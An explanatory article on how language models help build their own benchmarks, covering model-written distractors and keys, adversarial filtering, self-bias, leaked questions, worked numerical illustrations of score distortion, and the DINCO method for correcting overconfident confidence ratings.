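# Testing a Language Model on Questions It Helped to Write or Select

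## How a model can take part in building its own test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. People used to write nearly all of these questions, but many benchmark builders now have a language model write questions or wrong answer choices, supply the answers that count as correct, or choose which questions to keep. Sometimes the same model, or a closely related one, is later tested on that benchmark, and its score can then be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to its ability.

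### The parts of a question

Here is an invented example:

> Which planet has the longest day, counted from one sunrise to the next?
>
> A. Venus  B. Mercury  C. Jupiter  D. Neptune

An *item* consists of the question, its options and the *key*, which records the correct option. Here the key is B, Mercury, where about 176 Earth days pass between sunrises. The three wrong options are *distractors*. Jupiter and Neptune are weak distractors because both rotate in under 24 hours. Venus is a much better one because it takes 243 Earth days to rotate, longer than any other planet, and so often appears in lists as the planet with the longest day. But it spins backwards relative to its orbit, so the Sun rises again after about 117 days. A model trained on many such lists may well choose A, Venus. A *hard negative* is a wrong answer that someone chose or wrote because a model finds it plausible.

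*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes two kinds of distractors (wrong answer options), random and "smart". The random ones were answers to other questions in the same benchmark, so a question about a European country came with wrong options that were not places. A Llama model from Meta wrote the "smart" ones, producing three wrong answers that fitted the question.

The key is the answer the test counts as correct, whether or not it is true. If the builder had entered Venus by mistake, the test would mark Mercury wrong and reward a model with the same misconception. A distractor can also turn out to be correct. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used exam-question collection MMLU, has extra distractors written by a model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an MMLU-Pro item that asks how an element's atomic number changes after the element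 emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change". The paper estimates that the share of items with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. These figures are approximate because language models did the checking, and the best of them matched human annotators on about four-fifths of such judgments.

*Blind accuracy* is how often a model picks the key when it sees the options without the question. With four options, random guessing gives 25%. The four planets above contain no clue to the key. But if the distractors were Titan, Europa and the Moon, Mercury would be the only planet, and a model could pick it as the odd one out. A model that nearly always answers A can also beat chance without using the content of the options, if the key is often A. Ovcharov (2026) therefore showed each set of options in eight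 random orders in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a study of an exam for Ukrainian judges.

High blind accuracy does not always mean an item is bad, because a model may infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had models guess the missing question and counted an item as having a shortcut only if the guess was wrong. This reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

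Some tests also record a model's stated confidence. *Calibration* is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of its answers to a hundred items. It is well calibrated if about 90 are right, and *overconfident* by 30 percentage points if 60 are. Options like Venus are a natural place to look for overconfidence, since a model may choose them and state high confidence.

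### The jobs a model can do

The *target model* is the model that takes the test. It can also help make or mark the test by writing questions, writing distractors, supplying answer keys, filtering items or judging answers.

A model that does any of the first three is a *generator*. Builders can split these jobs up. For *MMAR* (2025), a test of reasoning about speech, sound and music, GPT-4o wrote only the distractors. It was instructed to write three per question, or one if the answer was yes or no. Each had to be plausible but factually wrong, and similar in grammatical form to the correct answer. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a score by the model that takes the test, the source of the questions and the source of the keys. This makes it possible to study, for instance, human-written questions with model-supplied keys. In the planet example, a person might write the question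 and a model might enter Venus as the key. If that model later took the test and answered Venus again, it would get a point for repeating its mistake.

A *filter model* is one whose successes or failures decide which items stay. Many papers call it the adversary. In the simplest version, the builder runs it once over a set of items and throws out those it answers correctly. *Adversarial filtering* repeats the process, removing or replacing items, or their wrong answers, that the filter model handles easily. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method for a test in which a model reads the start of a video caption and picks the likeliest of four endings. A language model first wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. The loop then ran as follows:

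1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and swap some of them for candidates that it rates higher.
4. Make a new split and start again, until the process settles.

People checked the resulting endings. The filter was a group of small classifiers that looked at style, such as length and word choice. It was separate from the language model that wrote the endings. A loop like this would soon discard Jupiter and Neptune from the planet item and keep Venus.

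The fifth job is marking answers when a test has no options to choose from. A target model might answer the planet question with a sentence about Mercury and its slow sunrises, for example. A model that marks such open-ended answers is a *judge*. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish judges that must work out whether an answer is right from judges that are given the key and only check whether the answer matches it. They measured how closely each kind agreed with a rule-based marker on mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A judge without a key can therefore introduce its own mistakes into the score, and if the target model is also the judge, these may be the same mistakes it made in answering.

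One model can do most of the work of building a test. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a system in which a single model writes the question, the reasoning, the options and the answer key, checking itself at each step. The model then answers its own question several times. If its most frequent answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses one. The item's difficulty rating is the share of the model's answers that differ from the key, and the harder items serve as examples for writing the next ones. The generator has therefore taken the test before any other model takes it. Multiple-choice items need no judge, but for open-ended tasks the same model can write the test and mark it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of a large language model (LLM)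 "LLM-as-a-benchmark".

The target model can also be involved indirectly, when another model in its family does one of these jobs. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or lineage, and its members may behave similarly. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors written by several models for the same questions resembled one another more than they resembled the human-written ones, and that those from Alibaba's Qwen models were the most alike. Similar wording does not by itself prove a shared advantage, but a builder who wants an independent result still has to consider the whole family. Ovcharov filtered with Claude Haiku 4.5 and based the main results on models that had no part in the selection, though one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from the same family.

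*Self-bias* is the gap between a model's standing on a test it made and its standing on a reference that it did not make. Raw scores will not do for this, because one test may simply be easier than the other. Yuan and colleagues in *Silencer* divide the model's score by the average score of a set of reference models, once on the self-made test and once on a human-made one, and subtract:

self-bias = (own score ÷ average score, self-made test) − (own score ÷ average score, human-made test)

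If a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 66% on the human-made test, where they average 60%, the ratios are 1.25 and 1.10, and the self-bias is the difference between them, 0.15. Xu and colleagues use ranks and need no human-made test. They take a model's rank on its own test and subtract its average rank on other models' tests, so a negative number in their tables indicates self-preference. Because the other models have biases of their own, this measures relative self-preference.

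### Why builders use models

The most obvious reason to have a model help build a test is to save money and time. Yuan and colleagues report that a BenchMaker item costs half a US cent and takes 0.38 minutes to produce. By contrast, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Xu and colleagues point out that a human-made test may not be feasible at all for languages with little written material.

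Tests also become less useful when they are saturated, meaning that the best models score near the ceiling and too close together to distinguish. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and in about 43% of those less than two years old. Builders therefore constantly need new and harder questions, but as models overtake people in some fields, it gets difficult to find people who can write them. It is unclear whether model-written tests stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation in fully synthetic benchmarks, but these are also young, and expert-curated tests showed comparatively little saturation for their age.

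Human writers also leave patterns in the questions they write. The classic evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid online workers had written the second sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentence alone. On the best-known dataset, it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Hurried workers had taken shortcuts. They used "not" or "nobody" to contradict a sentence, and to write one that followed, they often replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

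Professional exams have a similar problem. One item in Ovcharov's Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is to perform "various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the civil code's wording, so a reader who knows the code could pick it without reading the question.

Zellers and colleagues said they had a machine write the wrong endings in *SWAG*, and then filtered them, because of such patterns. Using a machine as the writer is not enough on its own to prevent them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated part of the online workers' job with GPT-4 and two other models, and the labels could again be predicted from the new sentences alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct answer from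 the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where the added distractors had lowered chance to 10%. Training makes this a harsher check than ordinary blind accuracy, and the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without it. Still, the comparison between the two tests suggests that the model-written distractors introduced patterns of their own.

### Overfitting and leaked questions

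*Benchmark overfitting* here means that one model's habits have shaped a test's items so much that scores no longer track the ability the test is meant to measure. This differs from the usual meaning of overfitting in machine learning, where a model has adapted too closely to its training data. Imagine a large astronomy test filtered to keep only the questions that one model gets wrong. If that model always confuses the length of a day with the time a planet takes to spin, the remaining questions will focus heavily on that confusion. A model with a different weakness will then do surprisingly well on what is still labeled an astronomy test.

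Leaked questions are a separate problem, in which test items, often with their answers, have entered a model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, after answering a problem from the programming test HumanEval, went on to write out the next problems in order, with the official solutions and even a typing error. It reproduced 96% of the test's problems this way. The paper distinguishes this from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark, for example with similar questions, without using the test items themselves.

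Leaks and benchmaxxing change the model, while overfitting in the sense used here changes the test, so it can happen even if no model has trained on any of the questions. Keeping questions secret protects against leaks but doesn't remove a filter model's influence on which questions were selected. Generating new questions also helps avoid leaked data, which Yuan and colleagues list as one use of BenchMaker, but the model that writes the questions can still influence the test. A test can have both problems if a model writes it and the published questions later end up in training data.

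### Four ways to build a hard test

Test builders combine the jobs described above in four main ways, and can use more than one of these in the same test. In *SWAG*, for example, one model wrote wrong endings and others filtered them.

| Way of building | How it works | The model's job |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the wrong answers | The question and key already exist, and a model adds the distractors. | Generator |
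| A model filters existing items | A model tries items that already exist, and the builder drops those it finds easy. | Filter model |
| People write items that a model must fail | A person submits a question, and it enters the test only if the model gets it wrong. | Filter model |
| A model writes the whole test | A model produces the questions, the keys and any options. | Generator, sometimes also judge |

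## Why writing and filtering can move a score in opposite directions

A model that supplies a test's answer key tends to score higher, because the test counts some of its mistakes as correct. A model used as a filter scores lower, because the builder has removed the questions it answered correctly. A model that writes only the distractors can also score lower, if they include the wrong answers it is most likely to give. The four calculations below use invented numbers to show what the size of each effect depends on.

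### Illustration 1: finding a model's own mistakes

Suppose a model answers the same open-ended question many times. It gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.50 and the true answer with probability 0.30. Other wrong answers make up the remaining 0.20. Assume that the samples are independent and the probabilities never change. The chance that ten samples contain the favorite wrong answer at least once is

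1 − (1 − 0.50)¹⁰ = 0.999

A different generator that gives this answer with probability 0.05 produces it at least once in ten samples with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. A builder who wants a wrong answer that a particular model is likely to choose will therefore almost always find its main mistake by sampling that model, but will probably miss it by sampling the other generator. Fifty samples would raise the other generator's chance to 0.92, but the answer would then be one rare mistake among many, and the builder couldn't tell from the samples which one the target model is likely to choose.

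Assume also that the model picks each option in proportion to how often it gives that answer when no options are shown. If an item has the true answer and three distractors that the model gives 5% of the time each, the model picks the true answer with probability 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%. Replacing one of those distractors with the model's most common mistake lowers that probability to 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 33%. The replacement doesn't lower the score of another model that never makes this mistake.

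The test counts the model's most common mistake as wrong only if the answer key doesn't come from the model. If the builder uses the model's most frequent answer as the key, that mistake will probably become the key. In an open-ended test, the model would then score 50% on this question, although it gives the true answer only 30% of the time.

Real models often repeat an answer more than this one does. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes runs in which 53 members of a graduate computer science course sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full-size GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of its samples on average. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the figure was 46%, and the wrong answers were often scattered. For 28% of the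 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every participant's run, meaning that at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. A handful of samples would expose most of these mistakes. Some of the consistency came from the position of the options, though. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions tested, so a builder could think the model consistently chose a particular wrong answer when it was only favoring a particular letter.

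A model related to the target may share some of its habits. If a related generator gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, ten samples would contain it with probability 0.89. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models' one-word answers in categories such as fruit. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 had unusual answers most similar to those of a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance. But none of the 5,460 pairs was unusually similar after the analysis accounted for each model's general tendency to give unusual answers. Naming an unusual fruit is not an error, so this is only indirect evidence about shared mistakes.

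### Illustration 2: wrong keys

Suppose a model, the generator, has written the answer keys for 1,000 items, and 100 of the keys are false. On the 900 items with true keys, the generator and a rival each give the correct answer 720 times. On the other 100, the generator repeats its false key 80 times and gives the true answer 20 times. The rival matches the false key 20 times and gives the true answer 80 times.

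| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 items with true keys | 720 | 720 |
| Matches the false key on the other 100 | 80 | 20 |
| **Measured score** | **80%** | **74%** |
| Gives the true answer on those 100 | 20 | 80 |
| **True accuracy** | **74%** | **80%** |

The test puts the wrong model first. The generator gains six points and the rival loses six, so a true deficit of six points becomes a lead of six. In general,

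measured score − true accuracy = share of false keys × (rate of matching them − rate of giving the true answer on those items)

For the generator, this is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 6 points. If 10% of the keys are false, a model's score can be off by at most 10 points in either direction, but that is enough to reorder models with similar scores. A model related to the generator that matched 60 of the false keys would score 78% when its true accuracy was 76%, so it would benefit slightly from a test it didn't help write.

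A false-key rate of 10% is realistic for some generators. In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini check mathematics keys from seven models and found about 88% correct on average, with a range from 82% to 93%. A model gets an advantage when it makes the same mistake as labeler and as test-taker, which they call "wrong label bias". It was the largest of the three sources of self-bias they measured.

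They also prove that the models in a group score, on average, at least as high on keys they wrote themselves as on keys drawn from the whole group. The proof treats writing a key and answering the question as two independent draws from the same probabilities. If a model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its answer matches its own key with probability Σ *p*(*y*)². It matches a key from a model with probabilities *q*(*y*) with probability Σ *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*). Averaged over the group, the advantage of self-made keys is half the average of Σ (*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))² over all pairs of models. The advantage can't be negative because squares can't be, and it is zero only if all the models have the same probabilities.

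The result does not guarantee that each model gains from being scored on its own key. A model that chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 agrees with its own key 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. It agrees 60% of the time with a key from a model that always gives the first answer. A model whose answers vary can therefore score higher on a more consistent model's key than on its own. The proof concerns only agreement, not whether the keys are correct.

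In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others, and the results matched the formula's predictions. Models less accurate than this reference model scored too high because they got credit for errors they shared with it, and models related to it sometimes gained considerably more. More accurate models scored too low because they lost points for correct answers where the reference model was wrong.

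### Illustration 3: keeping what one model gets wrong

Suppose two models each miss 300 of 1,000 items, so both score 70%. The answer key is correct for every item, each model always gives the same answer to the same item, and 150 of the misses are shared. A builder uses one model as the filter and keeps only the 300 items that model missed. On the filtered test, the filter model scores 0%, while the other model misses 150 of the 300 items and scores 50%. Filtering with the other model instead would reverse the two scores, even though neither model's ability had changed.

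The rival's score depends on how many misses the models share. If their misses were independent, the rival would miss 30% of the 300 items the filter model missed, or 90 items. It would score 70%, the same as before filtering. If the models missed the same items, both would score 0%. Filtering therefore lowers a rival's score only when the two models share more misses than they would by chance.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives an idea of realistic overlap. It compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that per-question results had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. For two models that each miss 30% of the items, with every answer simply right or wrong, a correlation *r* corresponds to a shared-miss rate of

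0.30² + *r* × 0.30 × 0.70

With a correlation of 0.53, an unrelated rival would share about 201 misses out of 1,000 items and score 33% on the filtered test. With a correlation of 0.67, a relative would share about 231 and score 23%. The 150 shared misses in the illustration correspond to a correlation of only 0.29, so the illustration may understate how much a filter lowers other models' scores. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same pattern in actual filtered tests, where scores fell for all models, and disproportionately for those built on the filter's own base model.

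The effect of filtering depends only on whether models miss the same items. The effect of false keys depends on whether they also give the same wrong answer, because a rival gets credit only if it makes the key-maker's exact mistake. Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, pairs that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no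 public connection between them.

Random choice is a lenient baseline because some distractors tempt nearly everyone. Two models with nothing else in common might both choose Venus in the planet question. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models ten benchmarks and asked each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure averaged 0.17 and the least alike averaged 0.09. The shared errors in raw counts therefore come partly from the questions and partly from the models.

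A filter from another company may not be independent either. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the larger of two Qwen judges made errors more similar to those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than to those of the smaller Qwen judge. That experiment compared very few models, whereas *Hidden Clones* found higher correlations within families across 136 pairs. Family is a reasonable first guess about which models share errors, but a builder can check directly by giving the models the same unfiltered items and comparing their errors.

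### What else a filter collects

A filter keeps every item on which the model's answer differs from the answer key, whatever the reason. The item may be hard, but the key may also be wrong, or the question may have two good answers. These flaws can be common in the filtered test even if they were rare in the original.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have false keys written by people, and the filter model never matches those keys. It answers 90% of the 970 sound items correctly and misses 97. The builder keeps the items the model is marked wrong on, which are those 97 and the 30 with false keys. Filtering has raised the share of false keys from 3% to 24%. If the filter model answers 98% of the sound items correctly, it misses only about 19, and false keys make up 61% of the kept items. A better filter model therefore leaves a test with a larger share of the builder's own mistakes, unless somebody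 checks the surviving items.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a comparable problem in grading. On hard tasks, four models that behaved consistently when given the same task again were marked wrong in 52 of 61 cases. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the key. In Ding's results, GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models all missed the same six of 46 GPQA questions. On one of these, all four answered D where the key was B. The key looks wrong, but models also share errors, so their agreement can't prove that it is.

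Ambiguous questions survive filtering for a similar reason. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. They score an adversarial question by the difference between skilled people's and skilled models' chances of answering it correctly, and lower the score when highly skilled people's results differ. A question that nobody answers correctly scores low because there is no such difference. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models kept more of the items whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. They could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and advised against using the filter model's score to measure a test's difficulty.

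### Illustration 4: apparent overconfidence

Filtering also distorts measurements of overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) calculates overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 items and gets 800 right, so its overconfidence is zero. If a filter keeps only the 200 items it missed, its stated confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 0%. The model now appears overconfident by 80 percentage points, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

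A much worse model would get the same result. If it also stated 80% on every item but was right on only 400, its true overconfidence would be 40 points, but it would appear overconfident by 80 points if only its 600 misses were kept. On a set made up entirely of a model's misses, measured overconfidence equals the model's average stated confidence. It can never be negative, and it doesn't indicate how often the model is right when it states 80%.

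Comparing models on the filtered set does not help. A second model might also state 80% confidence on every item, get 800 right, and share 100 of its 200 misses with the filter model. On the 200 kept items, it would be right half the time and appear overconfident by 30 points. Both models are perfectly calibrated on the full set, but the filter model looks far worse on the filtered one.

So far the filter model has given the same answers every time. The result changes if its answers vary between runs. In each row below, the model's expected score on the original set is 800 out of 1,000, the builder has kept the 200 items the model missed on the first run, and the model's stated confidence is still 80% on the second run.

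| How the model answers | Expected right answers on the 200 kept items | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| It always gives the same answer to the same item | 0 | 80 points |
| It is always right on 750 items, always wrong on 150, and right half the time on 100 | 25 | 67.5 points |
| On every item, it has a fresh 80% chance of being right | 160 | 0 points |

In the middle row, the model's first run misses the 150 items it always gets wrong and about 50 of the uncertain ones, and it gets half of those 50 right the second time. In the last row, all the misses came from bad luck, so the apparent overconfidence disappears on the second run. GPT-4.1 gave its most common GPQA answer in 89% of samples, which suggests that a four-option test would usually be nearer the top of the table. Its AIME answers varied more, so a second run could change more of them. A second run therefore removes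 the part of the effect that comes from luck but leaves the persistent errors, and a calibrated model can have many of these.

Picking the top model on a leaderboard exaggerates its ability because its high score is partly luck. The same kind of luck makes a model look weaker than it is when items are selected because it failed them. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that picking the leader inflated its score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. They checked their correction for this inflation by choosing the leader on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half.

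Using a separate model as the filter would avoid choosing questions because the target model got them wrong, but it would still make the test harder, and that alone can increase measured overconfidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables. The models were overconfident on the hard version of the task, where the guess had to be within one year, stating 34% when the true figure was 10%. On the easy version, which allowed 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 81% when the true figure was 92%.

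Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect, and have long disagreed about what it means. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed a single theory to explain both this effect and general overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to statistical causes. One such cause is that overconfidence is defined as confidence minus accuracy, so choosing items with low accuracy raises it unless confidence falls by the same amount. Another is regression to the mean, which Michael and colleagues consider the simplest explanation. If stated confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall less than accuracy does on hard items and rise less on easy ones.

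A set of questions that a model answered confidently but wrongly can still show what kinds of confident mistakes it makes. It cannot give the rate of those mistakes, because the rate also depends on how often the model was confident and right, and the filter has discarded those questions.

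## Using a model's own wrong answers to measure its overconfidence

A model's wrong answers can help measure its overconfidence if the researcher keeps every question, including those the model gets right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) does this with a method called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence). The model answers a question, writes several competing answers, and rates its confidence in each one separately. Only one of the answers can be right, so the ratings should add up to no more than 100%. If a model is 90% confident in each of three birth years for the same person, a researcher who doesn't know the person's birth year can still tell that some of those ratings are too high.

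The researcher has to ask for each rating in a separate prompt, because a model that sees all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. The researcher can ask for a percentage, or ask whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the model's confidence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

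### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin explain excessive totals by *suggestibility*, the tendency of an uncertain model to accept whatever claim it is shown. A model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They add that this may not be strictly irrational, because each prompt contains a different claim, and somebody having made the claim could be weak evidence for it.

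They tested the idea with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, adding up the model's confidence in ten answers to each question. If the model recognized its own ignorance, the totals would be near 1 on questions it got right and near 0 on those it got wrong. If its errors were firm misconceptions, the totals would be similar in both groups. If it were suggestible, the totals would be higher on the questions it got wrong. Both the mean and the median were higher on those questions, although some had totals near 0. GPT-4.1 showed the same trend on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions meant to be hard for leading models.

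Uncertain models can also lean towards "no". In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "no" to both a statement and its negation for 60% of the pairs on which it was least confident and 26% of those on which it was most confident. Training may also help prevent excessive totals. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained with a reward for good calibration kept its totals closer to 1.

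### Correcting the confidence

DINCO assumes that suggestibility multiplies all of a model's ratings on one question by roughly the same factor, β. If the underlying confidences add up to 1, then β is the sum of the ratings, and dividing by it removes the inflation. The full formula is

corrected confidence = *f*(main answer) ÷ β

β = max(1, *f*(main answer) + Σ *f*(*d*) × *w*<sub>unique</sub>(*d*) × *w*<sub>contra</sub>(*d*))

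where *f* is the model's rating and the sum runs over the distractors *d*. Because β is never below 1, the correction can lower a confidence but never raise it. It therefore does nothing for a model that rejects every answer.

The two weights stop the sum from counting the same possibility twice:

- *w*<sub>unique</sub> is 1 divided by the summed probabilities that each answer in the distractor set, including *d* itself, implies *d*. Two rewordings of one distractor get a weight of about one half each.
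- *w*<sub>contra</sub> is the average of two probabilities, that the main answer contradicts *d* and that *d* contradicts the main answer. A distractor that could be true together with the main answer gets a weight near 0.

A separate model trained for natural language inference supplies these probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a version of DeBERTa with 184 million parameters, far smaller than the models under test. It estimates only how the answers relate to one another, not which one is correct.

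To find distractors for short questions, they did not ask for wrong answers at all. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable ways of writing an answer at once, and so collects different answers that the model is likely to give. One TriviaQA question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with full confidence, then rated nine alternatives:

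| Answer | Confidence | Combined weight | Added to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
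| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The total is 5.91, allowing for rounding, so the confidence in "A gun" falls from 1.00 to 1 ÷ 5.91 = 0.17. The two jars of pickles together count as roughly one answer, and "A secret weapon" adds little to the total because a gun is one. The reference answer is "A machine gun", and Wang and Stengel-Eskin were unsure whether "A gun" is specific enough to be correct. The confidence falls because the model would have accepted a bomb or a stash of drugs just as readily, so the low figure does not mean that "A gun" is wrong.

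DINCO then averages this corrected confidence with a second measure, *self-consistency*, which is the share of the model's sampled answers that match its main answer. If half of the sampled answers in the example had been "A gun", the final confidence would be about 0.33. The two measures can differ a good deal. On 408 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was not the one it rated highest.

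### How much calibration improved

The usual measure here is *expected calibration error*. The researcher groups answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A score of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every band, and underconfidence raises the score just as overconfidence does.

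Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested five open models on TriviaQA and two commercial ones, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on SimpleQA, with 1,000 questions sampled from each test. DINCO used five distractors and five samples per question. The baselines included the uncorrected rating, self-consistency with ten samples, and the probability that the model assigned to writing its answer. These are the calibration errors:

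| Model | Uncorrected rating | Self-consistency | Probability of the answer | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.263 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.098 | 0.088 |

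DINCO had the lowest error for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, for which the corrected ratings without self-consistency had a lower error of 0.084. DINCO also had lower errors for all seven models than two baselines not shown here. One asks for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single prompt, and the other weights self-consistency by confidence. GPT-4.1 marked the SimpleQA answers, including its own, but it had the answer key and agreed with a human marker on 99 of 100.

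The method also worked on longer text. When Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies and rated the individual claims in them, the error fell from 0.433 to 0.076. Taking more samples did not replace the need for distractors, since Qwen3-8B still had a higher error on TriviaQA using self-consistency with 100 samples than using DINCO.

Without the weights from the inference model, the error of Qwen3-8B's corrected ratings rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the 0.240 with no correction. The weights matter because beam search often finds the same answer in different words, and counting each version in full lowers the answer's rating even though the versions agree.

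Lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings can also reduce its calibration error, even if the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A better check is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen3-8B, this score rose from 0.817 to 0.879, so DINCO separated right answers from wrong ones better. For GPT-4.1, the researchers also tested a version that used only the model's text output, asking it for a list of candidate answers and a percentage for each. Calibration error was still fairly low, at 0.161, but the score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.605, below the 0.644 of the uncorrected "Yes" or "No" rating. In that setting, the improvement in calibration seems to have come from lowering confidence in all answers.

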